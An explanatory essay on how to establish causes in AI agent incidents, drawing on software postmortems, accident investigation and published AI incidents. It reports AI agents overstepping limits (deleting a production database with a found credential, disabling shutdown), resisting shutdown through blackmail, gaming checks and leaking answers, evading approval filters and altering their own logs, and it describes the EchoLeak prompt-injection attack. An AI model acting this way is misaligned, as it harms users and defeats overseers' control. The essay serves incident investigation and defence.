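# Evidence standards for root-cause analysis of AI agent incidents

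## The parts of an AI agent and what makes one of them a cause

Root-cause analysis of an AI agent incident tries to find out why an agent did harm, or came close to it, and which changes would prevent a repeat. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools to act on a computer system or the internet, for example by editing code, sending messages or moving files. When an agent deletes the wrong data or breaks into a system without authorization, the model's developer, the customer and sometimes a regulator all want to know what went wrong. They may well disagree, because the developer can blame a careless configuration while the customer blames the model.

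Investigators of plane crashes and software outages have dealt with disputes about what caused a failure for decades. Agents make these disputes harder to settle because an agent's behaviour depends on several parts built by different people, and because the agent may act differently when given the same task twice. Investigators therefore need names for the parts and a definition of "cause" that lets them test whether a part was one.

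### How the loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. Software on the user's machine assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the permissions in force and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes. The text is either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times for a single request. Whatever the agent reads stays in the prompt in later rounds unless the software condenses the history to save space.

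This system has four parts. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to any input. The prompt is all the instructions the model receives, including the developer's system prompt and the user's request. The scaffold, also called the harness, is the software around the model that runs the loop, manages memory, grants permissions and executes tool calls. The environment is everything the agent acts on or reads from, including files, credentials, networks, web pages, people and other agents.

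Other writers divide the system differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also lists four components, but it puts instructions in the harness and treats tools separately. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) adds the user or institution that delegates authority. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort causes into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the available information) and cognitive errors. They acknowledge that the line between system and context is blurry, and advise analysts to put a factor in whichever category best points to a fix. The same advice applies here, since some factors belong to more than one part. A tool's description, for example, is text in the prompt, but somebody wrote it into the scaffold.

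In a hypothetical incident, a developer at a small company tells a coding agent to clean up the test database. The agent tries the test login, but the server rejects it. The agent then searches the project's files, finds an administrator's credential in an old configuration file and uses it to connect. The credential works on every database the company has, and the address next to it belongs to the production database, which holds the customers' orders. The agent deletes the tables and reports that the clean-up is complete.

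| Part | Candidate cause | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training left a tendency to look for another way in when access fails | Run a different model with the same prompt, scaffold and environment |
| Prompt | The request names no server and does not rule out other logins | Name the server, or tell the agent to stop if the login fails |
| Scaffold | The software executes deletions without asking anyone | Require a person's approval for destructive commands |
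| Environment | A credential with power over production lies in a readable file | Replace it with one that reaches only the test database |

All four can be true at once. Finding no fault in the model also doesn't rule out a fault elsewhere in the system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a model may do well on a benchmark while the harness around it in deployment grants credentials too broadly.

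### A cause is something you can change

To call the credential a cause of the deletion is to make a claim about what would have happened without it. Philosophers and statisticians pin this down with the idea of an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a "surgical" change. It sets one variable, and it affects the outcome only through that variable. Write X for the candidate cause, x for its state in the incident and x′ for some alternative. X is a cause of the behaviour if

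P(behaviour | do(X = x)) ≠ P(behaviour | do(X = x′))

while everything else stays fixed. The gap between the two probabilities is the size of the effect.

In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework, the operator do() marks a value that somebody set rather than observed. A barometer falls when storms are coming, but pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain. Suppose a company's agents delete things more often when their system prompts are long. If its engineers write long prompts mainly for agents with administrator rights, the pattern isn't evidence that long prompts cause deletions. To test that, the engineers would have to lengthen the prompt without changing the agent's rights. Anyone who names a cause just from reading a finished transcript (the stored record of a run) also risks mistaking a correlation for a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to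 Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that such a label doesn't distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside the failure, and they ask for replay experiments as proof.

Researchers have found such effects in all four parts. For the prompt, the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites tests by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when it faced deletion. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its goals, cut the rate from 86% to 18%. For the scaffold, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) relays an experiment by Lewis, who changed only how the software managed the model's input text and saw solved programming tasks rise from 43 to 72 out of 169. For the environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a benchmark on which agents fixed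 58.9% of bugs in a correctly reset code repository but 36.5% in one that carried over earlier changes. For the weights, *Why did my model do that?* compares several models in one test environment, where Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle on its employer at a substantial rate and DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

The approach is older than language-model agents; *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) applied it to small agents in grid worlds. Changing only one part at a time has since become harder. In Codex, according to Bolin, switching the model also switches a block of model-specific instructions, so a test of the weights tests the prompt too unless those instructions are held fixed. The choice of x′ matters because the claim that a prompt caused an incident is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative prompt.

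### Why one run proves little

Because the model draws its tokens at random, the agent in the example might delete the production database in three runs out of ten and stop to ask the developer in the other seven. An investigator who adds a line to the prompt, runs the agent once and sees no deletion has learned almost nothing, because about seven runs in ten would have ended that way without the new line.

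*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 programming tasks. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness from token sampling, did not make the runs identical.

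Rare behaviour is harder to reproduce. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each under fixed settings, and 10 of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data. At that rate, an investigator who repeats a run 20 times has about an even chance of seeing no violation, and needs 92 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Repeated runs measure whether a factor tends to cause a failure, but investigators of an incident need to know whether it caused that particular failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) calls the first general causation (smoking causes lung cancer) and the second actual causation (Jill's smoking caused Jill's cancer). Suppose deletions fall from 30% of runs to 10% once the prompt names the server. If naming the server never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have occurred, then the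 vague prompt accounts for two-thirds of the deletions that happen under it, and there is a two-in-three chance that it accounts for the one in which the company lost its orders. More replays would make that estimate more precise, but they could not establish with certainty what caused the deletion in a single past run.

### Why shares of blame exceed 100%

The deletion needed both the powerful credential and a scaffold that didn't require approval. Removing either one reduces the deletion rate to almost zero. Each is therefore responsible for almost all of the deletions, and their shares add up to about 200%.

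*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) treats each case of a disease as the result of several component causes, none of which would have been enough alone. In its hypothetical example, people who smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 per 100,000 a year, compared with 3 for those who only drink and 4 for those who only smoke. Among people who do both, removing smoking would prevent 9 of the 12 cases (75%), and removing drinking would prevent 8 (67%). These percentages add up to more than 100% because some cases require both exposures and are counted twice, and the sum of such fractions has no upper limit. Proving a fault in the environment therefore does not reduce the share attributable to the model.

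Rothman and Greenland also explain why people single out the last component to act. A light switch looks like the only cause of the light because the wiring was already in place. In the database example, the model's delete command can look like the only cause because the old credential was already there.

Some chickens develop yellow shanks when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, only one of which is susceptible, will conclude that the trait is genetic, while a farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will conclude that it is dietary. Similarly, a laboratory that tests several models in one environment and a company that runs one model in several environments can disagree about the cause of the same incident, even if both sets of measurements are correct.

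Interaction can also hide a cause. If two files both contain the credential, deleting only one doesn't change the outcome, so an investigator who tests the files one at a time will wrongly rule out both. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this as a common error in such experiments.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides blame among an agent's steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each step adds across all combinations of the other steps. On an artificial problem that ended badly only if two steps both went wrong, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, against a true total of 0.91. Repairing either step would have prevented the whole failure, so this split is more useful to an insurer than to an engineer.

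### Three questions in one sentence

An explanation such as "The agent deleted the production database because of an over-privileged credential" combines three questions that need different evidence.

Records establish what happened, including which command ran, under which login, and at what time. Permissions and safeguards explain what made it possible, and here the credential is a good answer. Explaining why the model chose to delete the tables requires knowing how its weights respond to that prompt, which can't be learned from a list of permissions. The quoted sentence would be equally true whether the agent misread the address or read it correctly and went ahead. Ezell and colleagues put cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request, closest to the incident, but trace them back to system and contextual factors. Because the answers belong to one chain, an investigator who finds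 one still has to look for the rest.

### Mistake or misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses two terms from Rohin Shah and colleagues to classify why a system caused harm. It was a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system went ahead knowing that the action violated what the user or developer wanted. "Knowing" is hard to apply to a neural network, because one circuit may register disapproval of an action that another circuit drives. The post avoids this problem by treating motives as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across many situations.

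The remedy depends on why the agent deleted the database. If it mistook production for the test database, clear labels and an approval step for destructive commands will probably be enough. If it recognised production and went ahead to finish the task, it may try to get around the approval step, perhaps by putting the deletion inside a script that the filter does not inspect. The company then needs closer monitoring and tighter access controls, and the developer may need to retrain the model. A wrong finding could therefore lead to inadequate safeguards or unnecessary work.

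The post collects ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In another, Kimi K2 Thinking was told to improve a prompt for solving maths problems and kept writing the validation set's answers into it, until the scaffold made it note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The ten cases were picked to make a point, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour has an innocent explanation. Even when clearer instructions stop a behaviour, that doesn't prove it was a mistake, because an agent that already knew the behaviour was unwanted might also obey a more explicit order.

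### How much a finding should move the investigator

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's action. *Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind that post, therefore relies on independent experiments that converge on the same answer. The likelihood ratio puts a number on what each of them contributes. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true, and it converts prior odds into posterior odds:

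posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator starts with a 5% chance that the database agent was misaligned, which is odds of 1 to 19. The transcript then shows that the agent erased its command history after the deletion. Say a misaligned agent would do this 40% of the time, and a mistaken one would do it 8% of the time while cleaning up files. The likelihood ratio is 40 to 8, or 5, so the odds become 5 to 19 and the probability rises to about 21%. If the history had been intact, the ratio would have been 60 to 92, or 0.65, and the probability would have fallen only to 3.3%.

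The same lopsidedness appears in real cases. Kimi K2 Thinking sometimes bypassed a check on its code when fixing the errors would have taken a lot of work. Researchers let it choose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, and it never chose that option more often after cheating than when it hadn't cheated. They still drew only a weak conclusion, because the model might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. Likelihood ratios from several findings can be multiplied only when the findings are independent given each hypothesis, so two experiments in the same unconvincing test environment provide little more evidence than one.

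How high the probability has to climb depends on what somebody means to do about it. Let C be the cost of acting on a finding of misalignment that is wrong, and L the cost of failing to act on one that is right. Acting is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + L)

Replacing the credential makes sense under either hypothesis. If L is 100, a monitor that reviews every command the agent issues might cost 10, which puts the threshold at 9%, and 21% exceeds it. Withdrawing the model from all its users might cost 100, which puts the threshold at 50%, and 21% falls well short. The threshold also falls as L grows, so an agent with access to a hospital's systems would justify expensive precautions on weaker evidence. A public accusation can also do harm, because each sensational claim that turns out to be wrong makes the next true one harder to believe.

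## How software postmortems and accident investigations establish causes

Companies that run large websites write a report called a postmortem after a serious outage, and transport agencies have investigated crashes for far longer. Investigators in both fields argue about what a root cause is and whether to look for one. AI companies have begun publishing postmortems too, mostly about products that got worse after a change.

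### A postmortem, step by step

*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, its root causes, what staff did to limit the damage and what they will do to prevent a repeat. Teams decide in advance which events require one. Common triggers are any data loss and any monitoring failure, since a monitoring failure usually means that a person had to discover the problem.

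Google's *Example Postmortem* describes an invented but typical outage of a Shakespeare search service. Traffic rises 88-fold after news breaks that a new Shakespeare sonnet has been discovered. Everyone searches for a word in the sonnet that appears nowhere else in Shakespeare, so the searches fail. Each failed search leaks a file descriptor, one of a limited number of slots that a server has for open files. The servers run out of descriptors and crash, and the service is down for 66 minutes.

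The trigger is the event that set off the failure, in this case the rush of traffic. The root causes include both that traffic and a bug that leaked a file descriptor on each search for an unknown word, which nobody had noticed because such searches were rare. Under detection, the engineers record that monitoring picked up the errors and paged the person on call. Each action item has an owner and a type, such as "mitigate" or "prevent". The minute-by-minute timeline shows how the team knew what was wrong. At 15:18 an engineer found signs in the logs that servers had run out of file descriptors, then confirmed the leak from the code. At 15:32 a colleague moved traffic back to clusters that had recovered, too early because of an arithmetic error, and this became an unplanned experiment when the clusters began failing in the same way within a minute.

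A later Google chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, describes a real case that looks more like an agent incident. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the automation failed partway, so they ran it again. On the second run, its list of machines to erase was empty, and another program treated the empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it had erased the disks of every machine of that kind worldwide. Few users noticed, and when something similar happened three years later, the fixes from the first postmortem kept the damage much smaller.

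Anyone who reads the code can see why the disks were erased, and the same empty list would have had the same result every time. When an agent deletes a database, the logs can show the command just as clearly, but the decision to issue it came from weights that nobody can read like code. The agent might also decide differently on the next run.

### Blame, and whether an agent can have any

Google's postmortems are "blameless", meaning they identify contributing causes without accusing any person or team. The writers assume that everyone involved had good intentions and acted properly on the information they had. Google takes this approach because people who fear punishment hide facts. It also argues for fixing systems because you can't "fix" the people who work with them. Google faults its sample of a bad postmortem partly for proposing to make humans less error-prone.

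Postmortems of agent incidents still need to be blameless, even though an agent has no job or reputation to lose, because the people around it know things that no log contains. One of them may be the engineer who left an administrator's credential in a readable file, who does have a job and reputation to lose.

The assumption of good intentions applies less well to AI agents. Between colleagues it is usually true, and it encourages them to talk. With an agent, part of the investigator's job is to find out whether it knew the action was unwanted, and an investigator who assumes good faith has decided in advance that the deletion was a mistake.

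An AI agent's developer can retrain it to fix a fault, and the new weights then reach every customer, which no training course for employees could match. But a customer usually can't retrain the model, and retraining can introduce new faults. Google's engineers still put most of their effort into the surrounding system. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, forbids agents to run on their developers' standing credentials and requires that no tool be able to take down production by itself, whether a human or an agent calls it. This restriction on tools limits the damage from both mistaken and misaligned agents. The paper also requires agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered and their reasons for acting, though an investigator can't assume that the logged reasons are the real ones.

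### Five whys, and which five

A popular way to find a root cause is to ask "why?" five times, a method associated with Toyota. Google recommends it in a footnote to its example postmortem. For the database agent in the previous section, the questions and answers might go like this. Why did the company lose its orders? The agent deleted the production tables. Why was it able to delete them? It had an administrator's credential. Why did it have that credential? The credential was in an old configuration file. Why was the credential still there? Nobody had replaced it. Why had nobody replaced it? The company has no schedule for replacing credentials. The company would then write a schedule as the fix.

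Another investigator might ask why the agent looked for a second login, and trace the cause to how its developer trained it. A third might ask why the scaffold ran the deletion without anyone's approval. All of these causal chains are true, and an investigator chooses which one to follow at the second question. A model developer and its customer have reasons to choose differently.

In Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), software engineer John Allspaw objects that the five whys method assumes every symptom has a single sufficient cause and may give a different answer when repeated. In O'Reilly's *The infinite hows*, he proposes asking "how?" instead, because people then describe the conditions that allowed the event. He grants that the five whys can start a team thinking.

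Allspaw argues more broadly that failures of complex systems have no root cause. He draws on Richard Cook, a doctor who studied how complex systems fail and concluded that failures need several contributing causes, "each necessary but only jointly sufficient". On this view, looking for the root cause of an outage makes as little sense as looking for the root cause of a day when everything worked. Allspaw suspects that people keep looking because managers want a quick answer and because a single cause can be blamed on one person.

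"Each necessary" is a little too strong, as the duplicated credential in the previous section shows, but the point about multiple causes survives.

Some of Allspaw's readers weren't persuaded. One cited Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 and crashed, killing 228 people, and argued that the root cause was that the pilots held the nose up, because a pilot with enough height can recover from a stall by diving. Allspaw answered that the pilots climbed for a reason, and that finding the reason is how you prevent similar accidents. Another reader complained that the advice was abstract and that he wouldn't know how to apply it at work. That complaint was fair, because engineers have to decide what to change after an incident. Google considers identifying the root causes and the trigger one of the most important reasons to write a postmortem.

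Engineers can start on a repair once they have found one necessary cause, long before the explanation is complete. But if the investigation ends with the repair, other causes can remain. Replacing the credential prevents this particular deletion, but the company will still have other logins and an agent that searches for them when one fails.

### CAST and probable cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) as an alternative to tracing a chain of events. CAST treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators gather the facts, then diagram the control structure, which includes every person, organisation and machine that should have kept the hazard in check, the commands each could give and the feedback each received. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did and why that made sense given its model of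 the situation. Then they look for problems across the structure, such as poor communication or gradually declining safety standards, and make recommendations.

In the database case, the controllers would include the agent, the scaffold, the employee who asked for the clean-up, the managers who set access rules and the company that trained the model. CAST would show that the employee got no feedback until the tables were gone, which none of the five-whys chains identified. It works less well for the agent itself. Investigators can interview a pilot about what the instruments seemed to show and check the answer against what they know of pilots. It is harder to establish what an agent believed about the database, and doing so may take experiments. CAST is also designed not to single out one cause, but a company with the budget for one fix may want more direction.

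The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, states a probable cause in its reports on major accidents, along with findings, contributing factors and recommendations. US law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, so naming a probable cause isn't the same as assigning liability.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against operator complacency, as well as the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board also reported that the car's software detected the victim 5.6 seconds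 before impact and never recognised her as a pedestrian, but it did not include this in its statement of probable cause.

Allspaw would recognise the habit of looking for the person who touched something last. But the board also lists the other factors, so a reader who disagrees with its ranking can argue for a different order. Investigators of agent incidents could use the same format, provided they list the model as a factor even when a person or a credential ranks first.

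### Undoing an update

Unlike the NTSB, AI companies have mostly investigated their own incidents, and their best evidence has been the change log. Software companies record each change to code, settings and prompts, so when a product gets worse, engineers can look for a change that shipped shortly before, undo it and see whether the problem goes away. Undoing a change is an intervention in the sense of the previous section, but an imprecise one, because it undoes everything in the change. Engineers also can't use this method if nothing changed before the incident. For example, the database agent may have run for months with the same weights, prompt and scaffold before it came across the credential.

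On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt that Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so the update almost certainly caused the sycophancy.

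The new system prompt helped even though OpenAI traced the fault to training. A successful fix therefore doesn't show where the cause was. If a firmer prompt stops an agent from deleting databases, the tendency to delete them may still be in the weights.

OpenAI was much less sure which part of the update was to blame. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) called "relatively thin", it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed had helped weaken the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI could have tested this by training versions of the update with one change left out, but it reported no such experiment. Outsiders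 had neither version's weights nor the reward signals, so they could confirm only that ChatGPT had flattered users and later stopped.

The tests before launch, including a trial with a small number of users, had looked good, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. A good test result is weak evidence that a fault is absent if the test wasn't designed to find it. OpenAI also overruled expert testers who said that the model felt slightly off.

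OpenAI had more evidence in 2026, when its models kept mentioning goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. This concentration led staff to a reward used in training.

### Several faults at once

A cause is easier to establish when a single update produces a single symptom. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had become worse, but the symptoms they described didn't match. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, attributes the problems to three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve the models to users.

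The first bug, which began on August 5, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until a routine load-balancing change on August 29, after which the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers, and their follow-up messages tended to go to the same ones. The second bug, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug was in the compiler that translates Anthropic's code for those chips, and it sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

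The traffic shares are good evidence for the routing bug. At its peak it affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and less than 0.0004% on Google's, so users of the same model could almost certainly avoid it by switching providers. For the character bug, the start date matched a change and the end date matched a rollback. The compiler bug was harder to pin down because it came and went depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4, and reversed the change there as a precaution. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), complained that the company's test for this bug prints the outputs without checking them.

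These faults don't fit neatly into the division between weights, prompt, scaffold and environment. The serving software sits between the weights and the scaffold, and when it drops a token, the model appears to have changed. An investigator who reruns an agent to test its weights therefore has to make sure the same serving software is running. Outsiders also can't easily check the finding that the model hadn't changed. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, guessed that the long-input machines ran a version of the model with somewhat different training, in which case the misrouted users got different weights. Privacy rules also restricted Anthropic engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

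On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public status log, listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company added another affected model, and by September 17 it had identified three bugs. Google advises publishing a postmortem within about a week of closing an incident, while memories are fresh, but a prompt report on faults like these may need revision.

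The complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and lasted six weeks according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). There were again three causes, which Anthropic described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. On April 16, the company added an instruction to the system prompt for the model to keep its messages short.

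The agent forgot its own plan because of a fault in the scaffold, though a user could reasonably have blamed the model. The fault got past code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic could rule out a broader failure because customers who called the same models directly, without Claude Code, were unaffected. It did not say what share of users were affected. Some users had their own evidence. According to *Mystery solved* (2026), Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD had already published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Customers who keep their agents' transcripts can show when the behaviour changed, even if they can't see why.

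### Taking a prompt apart

Anthropic tested the effect of the new line in its prompt by running ablations, removing one line at a time and testing the result. One evaluation out of a broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line. Removing it was easy and sensible, but the result is only modest evidence that the line caused the drop, because anyone who runs enough evaluations will find one that drops by chance. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic didn't report the number of runs, so readers can't judge how much less likely.

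xAI used the same method on its chatbot Grok, with a more dramatic result and fewer numbers. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that a code update late on July 7 had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Through ablations, staff traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

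xAI didn't publish how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line. It also held that the underlying language model wasn't at fault, as KnowTechie reported, and the ablations can't support that. They show that the lines mattered to this model. Another model given the same three lines might have been rude without praising Hitler, and a test of the weights would have to include one.

A rival explanation was an instruction in Grok's public prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which xAI had added days earlier, according to PolitiFact. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified", in a report reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users. If so, echoing other people's posts can't fully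 explain Grok's behavior.

Outsiders could test some of this because xAI had published Grok's system prompts after an earlier incident. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, restored the old version and promised to publish its prompts from then on, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. It never disclosed who had made the change or how, so the public had to take the explanation on trust. The New York Times later used the published prompts to run Grok with successive versions and ask each the same 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by July 11 the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A business version without the added instructions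 was much more neutral.

The reporters' version comparison, done without help from inside xAI, is better evidence about Grok's political slant than anything the company said. It can't show what produced "MechaHitler", because the reporters had the prompts but not the code that fed posts from X into Grok's replies.

About a week after the posts, xAI explained a related problem in its new model, Grok 4. According to the statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The search had returned material from the first incident. xAI adjusted the prompt and published the change. To show that the search results were the cause, someone would have to ask the same question many times with those results removed.

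## The records of a run and how the decisive step is found in them

To rerun Grok 4 without those search results, xAI would need a record of everything else the model read. Investigators depend on what somebody stored before anyone knew there would be an incident. Even with good records, they have to find where a run of perhaps hundreds of steps went wrong. Researchers have begun to use language models to find it.

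### Which record answers which question

Ezell and colleagues based their framework of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. They divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. The agent that deleted the company's orders may have overlooked the server's address (observation), read the address but taken it for the test server's (understanding), or recognised the production server and deleted the orders anyway (decision-making). Ezell and colleagues use these labels for visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

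The delete command would look the same in all three cases, so investigators need other records to tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues ask developers and the companies that deploy their agents to keep three kinds. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and of each scaffold component. System documentation and access cover how the developer built and changed the agent, and let investigators run it. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent got access to it and what state it was in. In the database case, investigators would need each kind of record to answer a different question.

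| Missing record | Question that stays open |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Did the developer's instructions encourage the deletion or fail to rule it out? |
| User's request | Did the agent exceed the request or carry out a badly worded one? |
| Files, emails and web pages the agent read | Did something in them mislead the agent or give it new instructions? |
| Logs of scaffold components | Did an approval step fail, or was there none? |
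| Chain of thought | Did the agent write anything about which server it had reached? |
| Tool calls and results, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Change logs and exact versions | Did the behaviour begin with an update? |
| Training documentation | Could training have rewarded looking for another way in? |
| Tool permissions and source of access | Who gave the agent the power to delete production? |
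| Tool state before and after | What did the agent change, and what had been wrong already? |

Investigators can work around some of these gaps. If the system prompt is missing from the log, an engineer may find it in the company's code repository. But nobody can recover a chain of thought that the company didn't store, or a web page that has since changed.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers demonstrated in testing and reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffold had let the instructions in and the data out. They couldn't tell whether Copilot had confused the hidden instructions with the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The advisories left out the logs and chain of thought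 that might have distinguished a mistake from misalignment.

Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include only redacted logs, the exact model version and harmless settings. Companies would keep the complete logs and provide them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also get access to the scaffold's code and the model, on the developer's premises if necessary.

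Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no storage. If an agent puts a wrong figure in a company's accounts and nobody notices for six weeks, the developer's copy may already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents that can spend money or use people's accounts, even when nobody has reported a problem.

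### What a replay needs

A transcript that a person can follow may still be useless for a replay. To restore an agent to its state just before the deletion, an engineer needs the message history exactly as the model received it. If the scaffold condensed the history, the company may have stored the full conversation while the model worked from a summary. Replaying the full conversation would give the agent information it didn't have at the time.

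The engineer also needs the files as they were at that moment, because an agent changes its environment as it works. By the end of the run, the tables are gone and the configuration file may have changed too. A scaffold could take a file-system snapshot, which is a copy of all the files at one point in time, at the start of the run and before each destructive command. An engineer could then rebuild the states in between by repeating the recorded commands. This would take less time and storage than copying everything after every step.

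The record has to identify the exact version of the model, because a developer can update the weights without changing the model's name. It also has to identify the exact version of every prompt, including any instructions that the scaffold adds for a particular model. It should include the sampling settings, such as the temperature and the random seed. This information won't reproduce the run word for word, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw runs differ even at temperature zero. But it lets the engineer sample from the same probabilities, which is enough to measure how often the agent deletes the tables.

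Live services are harder to preserve. A web search returns different results a month later, and the employee who answered the agent's question might now answer differently. The scaffold can store every response and play it back, but only in reply to the same request. If the engineer changes the prompt and the agent runs a new search, there is no stored result, so somebody has to simulate the service or connect the agent to the real one. Connecting it to a real database is dangerous, because a faithful replay with a working credential would delete the orders again.

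### Whether the log is true and complete

An agent with administrator rights can usually edit any file on the machine where it works, including a log of its own actions. Investigators of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to deal with both falsified and missing records.

An investigator has to know who could write to a log before relying on it. The agent writes the progress notes, code comments and final report, so these are statements by the party under investigation. The scaffold writes the log of tool calls, which is more trustworthy as long as none of the agent's tools can write to the file. People can also alter logs, and some have a motive to, such as an engineer who left a credential in a readable file or a company that expects a lawsuit.

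An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Some systems also store in each entry a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so anyone who alters an entry has to recompute all the later fingerprints to hide the change. These methods protect entries after they are written but don't ensure that they were accurate in the first place.

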